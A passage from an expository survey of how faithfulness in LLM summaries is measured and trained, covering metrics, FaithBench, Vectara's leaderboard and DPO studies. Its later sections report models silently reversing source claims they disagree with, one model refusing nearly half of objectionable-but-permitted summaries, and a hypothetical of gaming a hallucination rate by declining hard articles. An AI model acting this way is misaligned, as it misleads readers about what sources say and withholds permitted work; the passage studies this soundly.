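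The reference is "Millbrook library will close in March after storm damage to its roof". The journalist knew about the storm, but the article doesn't mention it. The table compares two rewritten outputs and a copy of the article's first sentence. The ROUGE-1 scores are calculated, while the entailment scores are invented but typical of what a good classifier might give.

| Output | Faithful | ROUGE-1 | Entailment |
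|---|---|---|---|
| Millbrook library will close in March after fire damage to its roof. | no | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| The town library will shut in March because the council cannot afford a new roof. | yes | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Millbrook council met on Thursday evening to discuss its budget. | yes | 0.27 | 0.99 |

The best summary comes second on both scores. The summary with the invented fire has the highest ROUGE-1 score because it shares eleven of its twelve words with the reference. The copied sentence has the highest entailment score, although it doesn't mention the library. Classifiers usually score a sentence highest when it appears word for word in the source.

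A better reference would correct the ROUGE ranking. If it read "Millbrook library will close in March because the council cannot afford its roof", the faithful paraphrase would score 0.71 and the summary that mentions a fire would score 0.64. The new reference would not change the entailment score, which doesn't use the reference. Source-based scores are still the better guide to faithfulness when references are noisy, as early comparisons with human judgements on XSum showed.

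### Eight reasoning prompts and three reasoning models

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, applied both kinds of score to 100 documents from each of eight datasets. These included news, chats, how-to articles, scientific papers and chapters of novels. GPT-4.1 summarised every document with a plain prompt and with eight strategies that added intermediate steps:

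- Four gave the model extra material to work from: hints about what to look for, key sentences extracted from the document, questions with answers, or numbered source sentences to cite.
- Two organised the work. The model either planned the summary first, or summarised the document in parts and combined the results.
- Two reviewed it. The model either revised its own draft, or wrote several drafts and output the one that a judge model scored highest (self-consistency).

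Three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, received only the plain prompt, since they work through intermediate steps on their own.

Yuan and Zhang used BERTScore to measure similarity to the references and AlignScore, a model trained to detect whether one text supports another, to measure consistency with the source. Across the twelve systems, the two scores had a correlation of −0.685. Self-consistency had the highest BERTScore (86.2) and the lowest AlignScore (60.0), while GPT-5 had the lowest BERTScore (82.5) and the highest AlignScore (72.9).

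They interpret this as a trade-off between quality and faithfulness, in which reasoning prompts make summaries more fluent but less grounded in the source, and reasoning models do the opposite. However, BERTScore measures resemblance to a reference, not fluency, and neither the human raters nor the GPT-based judge scored the finished summaries for fluency.

Another reading is that a summary that resembles these references will be partly unfaithful to its source. Some human summaries set a high standard, such as the EU's official ones in the 2026 comparison with current models, but the datasets here include CNN/DailyMail highlights and other texts that nobody wrote to serve as references. One of Yuan and Zhang's examples supports this reading. A WikiHow article on cutting vegetables into sticks says that pieces of two to three inches are best for cooking and that raw ones can be longer. When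 the article was summarised in parts, the summary gave two to three inches for all pieces, which the researchers marked as an error. The reference also leaves out the distinction between cooked and raw. GPT-5 kept it, which made its summary more accurate but less similar to the reference.

A third possible explanation is the length and format of the summaries. GPT-5's summaries averaged 36% of the length of their sources, compared with 26% for self-consistency, and in the WikiHow example GPT-5 used bullet points although the prompt forbade them. Extra length and bullet points probably make a summary less similar to a short reference without changing how faithful it is.

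The correlation is also fragile. Among the nine GPT-4.1 prompts, the correlation calculated from the published averages is only about −0.3, so the result depends heavily on the three reasoning models. With SummaC, the study's other source-based score, the correlation across all twelve systems is about −0.35. Some of the AlignScores also look wrong. On CNN/DailyMail, the plain prompt scored 83.5 and self-consistency 6.4, although self-consistency only chooses among several of the model's summaries. This dataset accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between the two methods' average AlignScores.

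Two PhD students rated summaries by five of the systems from 1 to 5, using three of the datasets. The last column gives the AlignScore across all eight.

| System | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 4.22 | 3.82 | 4.03 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1, self-consistency | 4.27 | 3.72 | 4.20 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4.1, summarising in parts | 4.22 | 3.83 | 3.77 | 67.3 |
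| GPT-4.1, extracting sentences first | 3.98 | 2.77 | 4.42 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5 | 4.42 | 4.48 | 3.17 | 72.9 |

The raters found self-consistency as faithful as the plain prompt, although its AlignScore was 12 points lower. They confirmed GPT-5's lead in faithfulness. The clearest trade-off in their ratings was between completeness and conciseness. GPT-5 included the most and was the wordiest, while extracting sentences first gave the shortest and least complete summaries without making them more faithful. The GPT-based judge scored the same five systems between 4.96 and 4.99 for faithfulness, so its scores barely distinguished them.

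Two source-based scores can also conflict. When Yuan and Zhang gave Gemini 2.5 Flash three budgets for internal reasoning, the largest produced the best SummaC score and the worst AlignScore on scientific papers. Determining which summaries were more faithful would require a human check.

### Judging with human-labelled examples

FaithBench, by Bao and colleagues, provides such checks for difficult cases. It contains 75 passages, each summarised by ten models, and the researchers chose passages on which automatic detectors often disagreed. Annotators marked every suspect stretch of each summary and gave it one of three labels:

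- Questionable: people may reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.
- Benign: general knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it, though the passage doesn't, so a reader would accept it.
- Unwanted: it is a clear hallucination and not benign, because it contradicts the passage or adds something both unsupported and untrue.

In the library example, the fire would count as unwanted. The storm in the reference is harder to classify, because it is true but no reader could confirm it from general knowledge.

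These labels matter more for some models than for others. Among Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, 48% contained an unwanted hallucination, and 83% contained a hallucination of any of the three kinds. The best automatic detector had a balanced accuracy of 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector catches and the share of clean summaries that it accepts. The figure is low partly because the selection favoured passages that detectors found hard.

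Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used the annotations to build a better judge, called FaithJudge. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take an article for which people have already labelled summaries by several models.
2. They give a judge model the article and those summaries, with the marked errors, their labels and the relevant parts of the article.
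3. The judge decides whether a new summary of the same article contains a hallucination.

In a test of the method on FaithBench, the judge assessed each summary with the other nine summaries of its article as examples. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best earlier method, which used the same model without examples. The judge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and accepted 176 of 203 clean ones. It caught more hallucinations when given more examples, presumably because different models make similar mistakes on the same article.

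The 84.0% balanced accuracy excludes the borderline cases. It fell to 77.6% when Tamber and colleagues counted the benign and questionable summaries as hallucinated. The judge accepted 50 of the 84 benign summaries, which many readers would also have accepted.

FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the human annotators' ranking than that of an older leaderboard, which used a small classifier. FaithJudge reversed six of the 45 pairs of models when all three kinds of hallucination counted, while the older leaderboard reversed 16.

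The method needs human labels for every article, so it can compare models on a fixed set but can't check a summary of a new document. It also shares a weakness with the entailment score in the library example, because a system could avoid hallucinations by copying parts of the article. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the usefulness of a summary to other tests.

### Vectara's leaderboard

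The best-known ranking of models by source-based score comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Its researchers also worked on FaithBench and FaithJudge. In late 2025, Vectara replaced the 1,000 articles behind its leaderboard with more than 7,700 new ones, which cover ten subjects, including law, medicine and finance, and are up to 32,000 tokens long. Vectara prompts each model to use only the passage, make no inferences and keep the summary to at most 20% of the passage's length.

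A classifier called HHEM, not a person, assigns the labels. It gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and the leaderboard counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. At the launch, these were the rates:

| Model | Summaries classed as hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (lowest) | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 | over 10% each |

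These results predate the frontier models of 2026. Vectara has continued to update the leaderboard, and the latest update listed on DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* page is from 11 May 2026.

Vectara also publishes each model's answer rate, the share of articles that the model summarised. The hallucination rate excludes refusals, so a model could improve it by declining difficult articles. The launch ranking of the top 25 therefore included only models with an answer rate of at least 95%. Even so, if a model with a hallucination rate of 3.3% had declined 5% of the articles and would have hallucinated on all of those, its rate on the full set would be about 8%.

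The other figure is the average length of the summaries. The hallucination rate is not adjusted for length, and longer summaries have more room for errors. This may help explain why GPT-5 did poorly here but had the highest human ratings for faithfulness in Yuan and Zhang's study, where it wrote long summaries. The two tests also used different documents and compared GPT-5 with different systems.

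The classifier makes mistakes. DEV.co identifies the current version as HHEM-2.3. In Vectara's own tests, described in *hallucination detection commercial vs open source a deep dive*, this version caught at least 76% of hallucinated summaries at every source length on one benchmark, while the free version caught at most 38%. False alarms matter more for the top-ranked models. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of faithful summaries, a model that never hallucinated would have a measured hallucination rate of 3%, almost the same as the leader's.

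Vectara has a commercial interest in showing that hallucinations are common, and it ends its announcement of the new leaderboard by offering readers its detector and corrector. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but outsiders can't repeat the test because the articles are private. Keeping them private does prevent developers from training their models on them.

### Can one label vouch for every sentence?

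Researchers train and test source-based scores on human labels, so mistakes in the labels carry over to the scores. Most benchmarks collect only one label per summary. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators apply this rule.

Suppose a summary has three sentences and only the last is unfaithful. If a faithful sentence scores 1 and an unfaithful one scores 0, the strict rule gives the summary its lowest sentence score, 0. The average is 0.67, and an annotator who judges by general impression may well call the summary faithful.

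The researchers had five open-weight language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. They then compared how well the minimum and the average of the sentence judgements correlated with the human label for the whole summary. The average correlated better for all five judges on HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, and for three of the five on each of the other two benchmarks. The differences were often small. For the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, the correlation on HaluEval was 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the minimum.

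Errors by the judges could produce the same pattern. In an eight-sentence summary, one false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the average by only an eighth. To rule this out, the researchers compared the judges with human labels for 492 sentences. Qwen3-32B was wrong on 10% to 14% of them, depending on the benchmark. Under the assumptions of their proof, all five judges made too few errors to explain the pattern.

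A manual check gives more direct evidence. The researchers looked for summaries labelled "faithful" in which each of the five judges had flagged at least one sentence. An annotator then reviewed up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark, checking the sentences that all five had flagged.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries that every judge flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
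|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

A "faithful" label is therefore much more reliable for individual sentences in some datasets than in others. Summaries with this label rarely contained an error obvious enough for all five judges to flag in AggreFact-CNN, but often did in AggreFact-Other. The samples are small, and the table excludes errors that some judges missed. HaluEval is a special case because its "faithful" summaries are CNN/DailyMail references. Many of the errors confirmed there were leftover text from web pages, so they are evidence of noisy references more than of careless annotators.

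Human labels for single sentences are more reliable, but they can still miss unsupported claims. On two further datasets with sentence-level labels, Zhang and colleagues split the sentences into smaller claims and again found that the claims' average score matched the human labels better than their lowest score did. Some sentences that people had accepted contained an unsupported claim.

Researchers usually choose the automatic score that agrees best with human labels, but if a summary with one false sentence among several true ones can still get a good label, a lenient score will agree with the labels better than a strict one. FaithBench reduces the problem by having annotators mark individual errors and giving each summary the worst label it received. Even so, its annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, sometimes agreed no better than chance until they had discussed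 their answers.

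## Preference pairs as training data: making summaries more or less faithful

People's judgements of summaries can be used to train a summariser as well as to score it. The usual format is the preference pair, two outputs for the same source with one marked as better. A reference gives the model an output to imitate, and a preference pair also gives it one to avoid. In the weekday example, ranking the sentence without a day above one with a guessed day would directly discourage guessing. But training on pairs, like training on references, doesn't check outputs against the source, so it makes a model more faithful only if the outputs marked as better are the more faithful ones.

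### Learning from comparisons

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with models fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They asked people to choose the better of two summaries and trained a reward model to predict those choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to write text that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. People preferred the results to the human-written references. But when the researchers optimised too strongly for the reward model's scores, those scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less. The reward also reflected overall preference, which can favour fluent writing over accuracy.

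Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the summariser on the pairs themselves. Let r₊ be the model's current probability of the preferred output divided by its probability before DPO began, and r₋ the same ratio for the rejected output. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log( r₊^β / (r₊^β + r₋^β) )

The loss falls when the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one. A higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

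Suppose two summaries differ only in their last word, where the preferred one gives the length of the Alder Bridge closure as "six weeks" and the rejected one as "six months". The earlier words have the same probability in both, so they cancel out, and training acts on "weeks" and "months". At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the probability of "weeks" rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and that of "months" falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the ratios become 2 and 0.25, and with β = 0.5 the loss drops to 0.30. If the rejected summary were also longer or clumsier, the model could lower its loss by changing its style and learn little about the duration.

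### Penalising only the unsupported words

Most words in an unfaithful summary are usually supported by the source. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore marked the unsupported words and penalised only those. They used separate good and bad examples instead of matched pairs, and no human-written references.

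Four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarised articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum and messenger-style chats from SAMSum. GPT-4o then marked every stretch of text that was inconsistent with the source. Of the 111,897 summaries, 64,219 had no marks and became good examples, and the other 47,678 became bad ones. Llama 3.2 1B wrote unfaithful summaries for 83% of the chats, compared with 30% for Llama 3.1 8B.

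Huang and colleagues compared three ways of using the bad examples, all combined with ordinary log loss on the good ones:

- Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the log loss on the marked words, so a word with probability p contributes log p.
- Unlikelihood training uses −log(1 − p) for those words, as in the method for revising hospital references.
- Task vector negation fine-tunes one copy of the model on good summaries and another on bad ones. It adds a share of the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts a share of the second's.

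The gradient ascent and unlikelihood losses differ most once a bad word is already improbable. Lowering its probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the gradient ascent loss by another 4.6, but the unlikelihood loss by only 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore keeps lowering the probability of words the model would rarely produce anyway, which probably explains why it destroyed the models' ability to write coherent text when the bad examples had much weight. It worked only when the bad examples had a weight of about 1%, while unlikelihood training still gave consistent improvements at 70%.

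The baseline was the same model fine-tuned on the good summaries alone, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding the bad examples. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings, from 1 to 5, of consistency with the source for the smallest and largest models.

| Model and dataset | Good summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, CNN/DailyMail | 4.14 | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.08 |
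| Llama 3.2 1B, SAMSum | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, XSum | 3.88 | 3.84 | 4.10 | 3.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CNN/DailyMail | 4.73 | 4.74 | 4.80 | 4.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAMSum | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSum | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.69 |

Unlikelihood training beat the baseline for all four models on all three datasets, by 0.06 to 0.24 points. Task vector negation lowered the 1B model's rating on all three datasets, although Huang and colleagues write that every method improved every model. GPT-4o both marked the training examples and rated the results, so a model could have learned to avoid whatever GPT-4o tends to flag. However, AlignScore, which does not depend on GPT-4o, also rose with unlikelihood training.

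The researchers did not measure fluency or coverage, or ask people to rate the output. One of their examples suggests that coverage may have suffered. In a chat, Pam is too busy shopping, cooking and cleaning to collect balloons for a birthday, and Robert offers to go if she texts him the shop's address. The baseline summary gave Pam's reasons but wrongly said Robert would provide the address. The unlikelihood summary corrected that error but left out the reasons.

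### TrueBrief: inserting errors into good summaries

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, used DPO to make small models more faithful. Instead of waiting for a model to make mistakes, they inserted them:

1. They took a human-written news summary as the preferred output.
2. Software found its names, dates and other entities, and a language model replaced them with close but false values.
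3. Llama 3.1 8B rephrased one or more of the sentences, adding details that the source did not support.
4. The altered summary became the rejected output.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with DPO and compared them with the original models and with models given ordinary fine-tuning on the human-written summaries. GPT-4o split each output into statements and checked them against the source. The faithfulness score was the share of statements that passed. GPT-4o also rated the other qualities from 1 to 5.

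| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | none | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.92 | 3.60 |
| 0.5B | fine-tuning | 0.73 | 2.54 | 3.91 | 3.52 |
| 0.5B | DPO | 0.77 | 2.66 | 3.91 | 3.56 |
| 1.5B | none | 0.81 | 3.22 | 4.45 | 4.30 |
| 1.5B | fine-tuning | 0.84 | 3.15 | 4.23 | 4.02 |
| 1.5B | DPO | 0.86 | 3.20 | 4.44 | 4.23 |
| 3B | none | 0.91 | 3.30 | 4.68 | 4.53 |
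| 3B | fine-tuning | 0.93 | 3.52 | 4.72 | 4.59 |
| 3B | DPO | 0.93 | 3.43 | 4.71 | 4.48 |

For the 1.5B model, fine-tuning on the references raised faithfulness but lowered fluency and coherence. DPO raised faithfulness slightly more and kept most of the model's original quality. At 3B, DPO only matched fine-tuning on faithfulness and scored a little lower on completeness and coherence. At 7B, the two methods were practically equal on every measure.

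Even the gain for the smallest model is uncertain. Another table in the paper gives the untrained and fine-tuned 0.5B models scores of 0.74 and 0.75, which cuts DPO's lead over fine-tuning from four points to two. DPO's score has a standard deviation of 0.04. The choice of inserted errors made a difference of similar size. Replacing entities gave a score of 0.71 without rephrasing, 0.77 with light rephrasing and 0.71 with heavy rephrasing. Lakara and colleagues think heavy rephrasing teaches the model to recognise a style instead of an error, but that doesn't explain the poor result for replacing entities alone, which changes the style least. Using three rejected summaries per source instead of one didn't help.

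The method also depends on the references being faithful to their sources. Suppose a reference says that the Alder Bridge opened in 1931, but the article gives no year. If the software that inserts errors changes the year to 1932, DPO will train the model to prefer "1931", although the article supports neither year. The model can therefore learn to avoid the inserted error without learning to leave out details that are missing from the article.

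### When the model disagrees with the source

DPO can also make summaries much less faithful. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how models summarise a document whose main claim conflicts with what they have learned. They wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of a research announcement, averaging 264 words. The documents in each pair are identical except for the main claim. For example, a large study concludes in one document that the Earth orbits the Sun, and in the other that the Sun orbits the Earth. Of the pairs, 386 cover safety topics such as health misinformation and prejudice, 248 cover facts and mathematics, and 306 cover contested questions on which a model should have no firm view.

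The researchers asked 22 model checkpoints (versions saved during training, or finished models) for one-sentence summaries. A language model judged whether each summary reported the claim unchanged. Its faithful-or-not verdicts matched the majority verdict of five human annotators on all 100 test items. The faithfulness gap is the percentage of faithful summaries when the summarising model agrees with the claim, minus the percentage when it disagrees.

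All 22 had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 are open model families with released checkpoints from several training stages, so comparing the gaps at each stage shows when the problem grew. The final stage in the table is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
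| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

For Tulu-3 70B, almost all of the change was in documents the model disagreed with. After DPO, it still summarised 96.7% of the documents it agreed with faithfully, but only 65.5% of those it disagreed with, down from 92.9%. On safety topics, the share of documents it disagreed with but summarised faithfully fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. The share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that weakened it rose from 2.3% to 4.9%.

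GPT-4o produced a silent reversal when it summarised a document claiming that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. The summary said that a study had found "consistent evidence refuting the claim". This sentence is fluent, and it would leave a reader correctly informed about radiation but misled about what the document said.

Silent reversal is an intrinsic hallucination because the model changes what the source says about a topic or entity already there. It adds no new one, unlike the invented dates and names in earlier sections. Poor reading is an unlikely cause, since the same model handled nearly all the matching documents correctly. Entity matching would miss the reversal, and ordinary faithfulness tests would seldom reveal it because their sources rarely contain claims that a model has learned to reject.

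Other models failed more visibly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, 32.3 points, but on safety topics it refused to summarise 46.6% of the disagreeable documents and reversed only 1.3%. The judge also counted phrases such as "according to the document" as unfaithful hedging, although Rashkin and colleagues based their attribution test on almost the same phrase. That strictness enlarges some gaps but can't explain the reversals.

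The documents were also unusually forceful, because the researchers wanted the false claims to look credible. When seven models summarised 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, 37% to 46% of their summaries were unfaithful by the same standard. Most of the unfaithful summaries softened the claim. Only two of 4,592 responses reversed it, including responses in which the models first reasoned step by step. The 46.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models silently reverse claims in ordinary use.

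### Did safety training cause it?

The measured gap grew sharply between two stages of training. Zahraei and colleagues propose that the cause was preference pairs in which a faithful summary of an objectionable claim was labelled the worse output because repeating the claim seemed harmful. They did not count such pairs in the Tulu-3 or OLMo-3 data.

In a controlled experiment, they trained two models from the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B using the Tulu-3 procedure, one with all the data and one without examples in which the assistant refused, warned or otherwise acted out of caution. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training equal. The table shows the faithfulness gap in points.

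| Training | Safety topics | Facts and mathematics | Contested questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| Supervised, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| Supervised and DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| Supervised and DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data reduced the gap on safety topics after DPO by 7.5 points, so that data probably contributed, but most of the gap remained. DPO added 11.5 points to the overall gap without the safety data and 12.1 with it. On safety topics, it added 18.0 points without the data and 23.3 with it. Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics, but by these figures it is a secondary one.

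The experiment doesn't rule out their proposed cause either. The filter's instructions were to keep responses that only corrected a fact or disagreed without trying to moderate the content, so any pairs that rewarded the model for correcting a false claim could have stayed in the filtered data.

A simpler explanation would account for more of the results. Preference data usually rewards true answers, so a model may also favour true statements in tasks where it should report what someone else has claimed. This would explain why the gap grew on facts and on mathematics, where errors are not offensive, and why it stayed near zero on contested questions. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation directly.

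The researchers also tested the reward model released with Tulu-3 on pairs of responses they had written from templates. It scored the faithful response higher in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics and 97.4% on contested questions, so it did not generally penalise faithful reports on these pairs. On simple factual falsehoods, however, it scored the unfaithful response higher about 77% of the time, which fits the idea that it rewards truth in general. This evidence is indirect, because DPO learns from preference pairs and not from this reward model. The result on safety topics also changed when the researchers used real model outputs instead of templates. In one test, the unfaithful outputs scored slightly higher on average, but not significantly. In another, which used outputs from successive steps of DPO, the unfaithful outputs scored higher at every step, and the difference was significant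 at all eight steps for OLMo-3 7B and at four of ten for Tulu-3 8B. The researchers think the real unfaithful outputs scored higher because they were well-written corrections, while the templated ones were cruder.

Finally, the researchers replaced the DPO data for Tulu-3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred output faithfully reported a claim the model disagreed with. The resulting model had a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO version, which they describe as halving the gap. But the checkpoint they started from, before any DPO, had a gap of only 6.3 points with the same prompt. The new pairs therefore made the model less even-handed, though by much less than the original data did. This may be partly because the new dataset was much smaller. The researchers did not test whether the retrained model was still safe and capable.

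### Correcting a false source openly

Suppose a clinic asks a model to summarise a leaflet that claims a vaccine causes autism. If the summary silently reverses the claim, staff may think the leaflet is sound and hand it out, while if it repeats the claim without comment, a reader who doesn't know better may believe it. The summary can avoid both problems by reporting the claim and adding a separate note that the evidence contradicts it. Zahraei and colleagues count such summaries as faithful, and in their tests Gemma 3 27B wrote them for 24.4% of the disagreeable documents on safety topics.

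An open correction is also safer when the model is wrong, as it may be if its knowledge is out of date or a new study has overturned what it learned. A silent correction would then remove the finding the reader most needs, whereas a mistaken note would leave it in the summary. Refusing to summarise hides nothing either, but it doesn't help a moderator or researcher who needs to know what a document claims.

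Strictly, the note is an addition that the source does not support. Keeping it separate lets readers distinguish the document's claims from the model's, much as scoring restatements and explanations separately does for medical summaries. An automatic score that checks every sentence against the source would still penalise the note, and preference data built from such a score would too.

Prompts can have the same effect. When the researchers told models to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge or opinion, GPT-4o's faithfulness on disagreeable documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, though the radiation summary came from this condition. Gemma 3 12B's fell from 86.7% to 80.1%. Without the instruction, Gemma had often reported a prejudiced claim accurately and added a note. The instruction ruled out the note, and the model more often changed the claim.
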